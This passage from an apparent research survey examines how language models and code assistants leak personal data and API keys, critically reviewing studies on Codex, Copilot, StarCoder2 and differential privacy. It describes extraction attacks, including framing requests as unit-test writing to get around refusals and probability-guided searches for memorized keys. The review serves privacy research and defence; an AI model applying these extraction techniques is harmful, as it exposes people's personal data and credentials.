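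One likely reason for the difference is where the PII was. Furukawa and Oprea put it in the replies that the models learned to write, because standard fine-tuning trains a model to predict only the reply, not the user's message. Given only a person's name, their 7-billion-parameter model had the right email address among its 50 best guesses 15.9% of the time, compared with 7.9% before fine-tuning. This shows that the model associates names with addresses, rather than that it recalls training text verbatim. The attack needs access to token probabilities. Birth dates, which can't be inferred from a name, almost never came out this way.

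The newer studies also found a weaker link between repetition and leakage than Lukas's team did. In the discharge letters, the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often it leaked. Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent effect, but their data contained fewer than ten copies of each item. These results are compatible with leakage rising in proportion to repetition, because Lukas's team averaged over all names with the same number of copies, and an average can rise steadily while individual names vary widely.

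### Suppressing PII inside a trained model

Scrubbing and DP must be applied before or during training. Retraining an existing model may be too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to block PII inside it. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) proposes removing the parts of a fine-tuned network responsible for leaks. *PrivacyScalpel* (Frikha et al., 2025) instead suppresses internal features linked to PII, and reportedly reduced email address leakage from 5.15% to zero with almost no loss of performance.

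A model that leaks less may still retain the data. In the discharge-letter study, preference training reduced the number of names that a model with 8 billion parameters got right to 3. The original model, which had not been trained on the letters, had guessed 83. A model that had only forgotten the letters should still guess about as well as the original, so this one had learned to avoid writing names.

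Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested whether suppressing a model's internal features acts on PII in particular or just disrupts the model. They used three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on synthetic medical notes. They found features to suppress with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. For each of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of PII, they chose the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the correct PII. As a control, they disturbed the model's activity by the same amount in a random direction.

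Suppression seemed to work in 17 of the 36 cases by the usual measure, a drop in probability. Only one case passed when the team also required the correct PII to fall in the model's ranking of possible tokens and the effect to be at least five times that of a random disturbance. In one of the failed cases, the team tried 20 other directions from the same autoencoder, and all of them suppressed names more strongly than the chosen feature.

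The side effects support the same conclusion. The team measured general performance in three cases. Accuracy on medical and general knowledge questions did not fall in the case that had passed, but it dropped by 12 to 34 percentage points in the other two. A model with such a drop gives correct PII a lower probability because it has become worse at predicting text in general.

This experiment could not show whether suppression erases memorized data, because the people in the test were not in the fine-tuning data. Lee and colleagues also did not try to extract PII from the altered models. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports a test that used extraction attacks on GPT-Neo. Subtracting a learned "PII direction" from the model's internal activity reduced the number of extracted records by a factor of 1.08 to 5, usually without making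 the generated text worse. In the same study, DP fine-tuning was effective but made the model substantially less useful.

Subtraction of this kind happens while the model generates text and leaves the weights unchanged. It can protect a service that users reach only through the company's own servers, but anyone with a copy of the weights can skip it. A convincing test of erasure would compare the altered model with one trained without the data, and check that an attacker with full access to the weights learns no more about that data from the altered model than from the other.

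## Personal data and credentials from code models

Code models learn mainly from public repositories, which hold a project's files along with their earlier versions. Programmers often publish working keys in these repositories by accident, because the quickest way to give a program its key is to paste it into the source code. Deleting the key later doesn't help much, because the project's history still contains it.

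Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, ran the first large-scale study of credentials leaked on GitHub. They examined billions of files, partly by watching new public changes for nearly six months, and found credentials in more than 100,000 repositories. Thousands of new credentials appeared every day. Keys were still easy to find five years later. For *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024), Nie, Xu and colleagues searched public code in five programming languages for six common types of key, and had 25,353 files after removing duplicates and false matches.

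GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for detecting secrets, reports on its page *GitHub Copilot Security and Privacy* that 4.6% of public repositories leaked at least one secret. The figure was 6.4% in a sample of about 20,000 repositories whose developers used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot users may write more code that needs keys, so the gap does not show that Copilot supplied the extra secrets.

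An owner who notices an exposed key can cancel it, which makes the copy a model memorized useless, but people can't cancel personal information such as a birth date.

### Personal data from Codex

Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023), in *CodexLeaks*, tested Codex, the OpenAI model that Copilot used at the time. They looked for 19 categories of information in three groups: identifiable information such as email addresses and birth dates, private information such as medical records, and secrets such as passwords. They wrote 512 prompts, most of them from templates that imitated a piece of code or a data file with a value missing. Codex gave five short outputs for each prompt, and the team narrowed these 2,560 outputs down in three steps:

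1. A membership test discarded outputs that seemed unlikely to come from the training data, which left 1,443.
2. A GitHub search kept the 124 outputs that had between 1 and 100 matches. The team assumed that a string with more matches was too common to be private, and it could not confirm a string with none.
3. Two team members read the matching files and judged that 43 outputs contained real personal information.

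The 43 leaks are 1.7% of the outputs. The team reports them as about 8% of the prompts, which assumes that each leak came from a different prompt.

The first step, a membership test, probably discarded some real leaks. On CodeParrot, a model with public training data, the test kept 89% of the memorized outputs and 80% of the others, so it did little better than discarding outputs at random. On Codex, it discarded 44% of the outputs.

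Of the 43 leaks, 33 were identifiable information, 6 were private information and 4 were secrets. Niu and colleagues attribute the low number of secrets to GitHub's secret scanning, which warns developers about exposed keys. Their limit of 10 tokens per output may also have cut long keys short.

In 30 of the 43 cases, the data belonged to someone other than the person in the prompt, often someone whose details were in the same file. The team suspects that safeguards against verbatim copying pushed Codex toward neighboring data. Weak association, which Huang, Shao and Chang found in their email study, is a simpler explanation. The format of a prompt may bring out a memorized record, while the name has little effect on whose record appears. Many of the prompts also gave only a common first name, which did not identify a particular person.

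Fourteen of those 30 cases were birth dates, which are weak evidence of memorization. There are only about 29,000 dates in 80 years, so a date the model invents can easily match somebody's birth date in public code. The searches often included some text around the date, which makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The team also searched GitHub for the 43 successful prompts. The top results revealed personal information for only 9 of them, so in most cases Codex produced data that a quick search with the same words would have missed.

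### What Copilot's 2,702 "credentials" were

*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* focused on keys. Huang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the 2022 email study, collected 900 public files containing keys of 18 types. They removed the key from each file and asked six code tools to fill the gap. This tests verbatim recall, because the prompt is the code that surrounded the key. The table shows the results for Copilot, which they tested in July and August 2023.

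| Stage | Number | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 8,127 | Copilot put something in the gap. |
| Plausible secrets | 2,702 | The suggestion looked like a key of the right type. |
| Found on GitHub | 200 | Copilot had almost certainly learned the string. |
| Identical to the removed key | 103 | Copilot recalled the key from the code around it. |

Only 7.4% of Copilot's 2,702 plausible secrets matched anything on GitHub. In the same study, Amazon's CodeWhisperer produced 129 plausible secrets, of which 18 matched. A model trained on thousands of keys can learn their prefix and length and generate new characters for the rest. Other publications have nevertheless described the 2,702 plausible secrets as leaked credentials. Nie and colleagues write that Copilot "generated 2702 hard-coded credentials", and GitGuardian's *Yes GitHub Copilot Can Leak Secrets* says the researchers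 collected that many, although it adds that at least 200 were real.

The 200 matches may be an undercount. GitHub's search has the gaps described earlier. Developers also tend to delete exposed keys they discover, so the search is most likely to miss the keys that somebody cared about. Some of the other 2,502 strings may be memorized keys that have since been deleted, but the results don't distinguish them from invented strings.

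The 97 matches that differed from the removed key are more worrying in principle than the 103 recalled keys, because someone with the original file might not already have them. The odds against guessing a random key are too high for coincidence to explain these matches, although some may be sample keys that programmers have copied into many projects.

The study does not show that Copilot gave anyone access to a real account. For ethical reasons, the team checked only three types of key, all for sandboxes (test environments with no real customers or money). Two keys worked, and both were examples from the documentation of the payment company Stripe. Nobody knows how many of the other matches were still active.

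Copilot has an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. Turning it on roughly halved the number of plausible secrets and reduced the number found on GitHub from 200 to about 70. A perfect filter would have blocked all 200, since they were all in public code. A filter that looks for long matching passages could easily miss a memorized key surrounded by new code, which may be why some secrets still got through.

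### Why some random keys are easier to memorize

Two keys of the same length can look equally random but differ in how easily a model memorizes them. Models process text as tokens rather than characters, and many use byte-pair encoding to produce the tokens. This method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text. Common words end up as one token. A random key breaks into irregular pieces, and some keys contain more long pieces than others.

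*Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs* (2025) found that some of the secrets that code models memorize most easily have high entropy (unpredictability) at the character level but low entropy at the token level. The paper calls this "gibberish bias" and attributes it to a mismatch between the tokens common in the training data and those common in secrets.

A model could be more likely to reproduce a key in full if the key splits into fewer tokens. Suppose a model gives each correct token of a 24-character key a probability of 0.9. It produces the whole key 8% of the time if the key splits into 24 tokens, and 43% of the time if it splits into eight. This is only an illustration, because real probabilities vary from token to token and a longer token can be harder to learn. Newer models tend to have larger vocabularies, so each token could cover more of a key.

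Nie's team found a related pattern in StarCoder2, an open code model with 15 billion parameters. They compared 311 real keys and 311 invented ones that the model had generated. They used live connections and GitHub searches to tell the two apart, and excluded documentation examples. The real keys usually came out in tokens of several characters, while the invented ones often came out one character at a time. For real Google keys, around the first five tokens had fairly low probabilities, but by the tenth the probability was above 0.9. The early tokens probably determine which memorized key the model reproduces, which makes the later ones predictable.

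This pattern fits the tokenization finding but doesn't confirm it. Nie's team compared memorized keys with made-up ones. A direct test would compare the real keys a model memorized with real keys in its training data that it didn't memorize.

The team used these differences to steer models toward tokens that seemed to belong to real keys. Across five code models and 1,200 files, this method recovered 1,076 real keys, compared with 230 for the method from the Copilot study. Most of the improvement didn't need the steering, since an ordinary search that kept the five most probable continuations at each step found 845. Both searches use token probabilities, which many commercial services hide.

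### Personal data in generated test cases

Recent chatbots often refuse to give out personal data when asked for it directly. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether an ordinary programming task would get models to reveal it instead. The researchers asked each model to write code for a realistic application, such as a business program that handles customer records, and then to write unit tests for it. A unit test runs code on sample inputs to check that it works, so the models had to supply names, addresses or keys.

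The tests covered three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS) and two DeepSeek models (V3 and R1), all older than the leading models of late 2026. The figures below are averages per model.

| Stage | OpenAI models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases requested | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Requests accepted | 3,642 | 4,146 |
| Values that another model judged plausible | 1,489 | 1,457 |
| Values with 1 to 100 matches on GitHub | 302 | 195 |
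| Leaks that human reviewers confirmed | 106 | 80 |

The confirmed leaks amount to 1.8% of the requested test cases for the OpenAI models and 1.3% for the DeepSeek models. Two reviewers read the matching files and rejected documentation, test data and fictitious examples, so these counts are more reliable than those from a GitHub search alone.

The counts of confirmed leaks are still not counts of memorized strings, because a model can produce a name, user name or birth date by chance. These made up 44% of the confirmed leaks from the OpenAI models and 28% of those from the DeepSeek models. Secret keys are better evidence of memorization. The reviewers confirmed an average of eight per OpenAI model and six per DeepSeek model, from 400 test cases each. Even for keys, the team sometimes searched for only part of the string, and a partial match is weaker evidence than a full one.

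The prompts could also have caused false leaks. They included formats and sample values from a library that the team expanded with leaks from earlier runs, so a model could have copied a real value from its prompt. But when the team removed the library, the models still produced 58% of the leaks the full method found, so copying from the library cannot account for most of the result.

When Ge and colleagues dropped the test-writing step, refusals rose from 35% to 70% and the method recovered only 23% of the original leaks. They take this as a sign that the indirect request gets around the models' safeguards. If so, training a model to refuse hid some of the personal data without removing it from the weights.

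### API keys from models that show only text

*Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) studies whether outsiders can recover keys from a model when they can see only the text it generates. The paper reports a controlled experiment and a small demonstration on deployed models, which support very different conclusions.

The researchers put 500 keys, 100 for each of five services, into short pieces of code and fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on that code. Their method collects a model's answers to variations of standard code, trains a second model to imitate those answers, and searches the second model for likely keys. The second model runs on their own computer, so they can see its token probabilities and query it as often as they like.

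On average, the method recovered 35 of every 100 keys from two of the models and 49 from the third. Taking each model's most likely continuation recovered 28 and 30 from the first two and 44 from the third. The recovery rates were therefore high mainly because the models had memorized the keys well, and the more elaborate search raised them modestly.

Results varied widely between services. The best versions of the method recovered 56 to 65 Google keys per model but only 6 to 17 OpenAI keys. OpenAI's keys are longer, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake, but length cannot explain why the number of Stripe test keys recovered ranged from 5 in one model to 60 in another. With prompts close to the original code, only about 24% of the plausible Google keys and about 2% of the plausible OpenAI keys were real.

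These rates are a poor guide to ordinary models, because a model fine-tuned on a small set of examples that all contain keys is far more likely to memorize a key than a model trained on trillions of tokens in which the key appears once.

In a demonstration, Zhao and colleagues gave the same code to three deployed models. Alibaba's Qwen3-27B returned two DeepSeek keys and a Google key, OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 returned one DeepSeek key, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 returned two. All six keys matched public text on GitHub. For ethical reasons, the team did not test whether the keys worked.

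If the keys look random, a model is very unlikely to have matched them by guessing, but they may have been public samples or no longer active. A model that could search the web during the test might also have looked the key up. Six chosen examples cannot give a leak rate, because that requires knowing how many attempts produced nothing.

### Differential privacy for code completion

Companies that want to train code assistants on private repositories have tried differential privacy (DP), which limits the influence of each training record. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, fine-tuned six code models on 25 popular Python projects created after the models' release. They gave each model 50 tokens from the training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. With DP, the models reproduced less of every type of text tested, including licenses,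 documentation and program code. They still wrote working code about as well as before, and sometimes better.

They did not test keys separately, and their version of differential privacy protects each training snippet rather than each key. They also cut the files into overlapping snippets, so the same line could appear in more than one snippet.

In a January 2026 study from the software company JetBrains, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter completion model on the company's private internal code, written in the Kotlin programming language. A membership test, which tries to tell whether a piece of code was in the training data, scored 0.901 on the model trained without differential privacy and 0.606 on the one trained with it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

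The model fine-tuned with differential privacy (DP) did nearly as well as the one fine-tuned without it on a measure of how closely suggestions matched the real code. It scored 74.8, compared with 75.3 without DP and 69.3 before fine-tuning. On the other two measures, it kept only about 70% of the improvement from fine-tuning without DP.

The model without DP trained on 8 million examples and the DP model on only 80,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DP. The smaller training set could explain some of the drop in the membership score, and it probably explains some of the lost quality. A third model, trained on the same 80,000 examples without DP, would have separated the two effects.

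Grigorenko and colleagues did not try to extract keys, so the formal guarantee is the only guide to how well their model would protect one. They used an ε of about 30, which lets a single record make an outcome about 10¹³ times as likely. That is far too loose to guarantee that an attacker can't tell whether a record was in the training data. But a random key with 8 × 10²⁴ possible values is so hard to guess that, if it occurs in only one record, an attacker's chance of getting it in one try is at most about one in 750 billion, plus the allowance δ. Programmers who paste a key into one file often paste it into others, though. If the same key occurs in two records, the factor rises to about 10²⁶, more than the number of possible keys, and the guarantee no longer limits the attacker.
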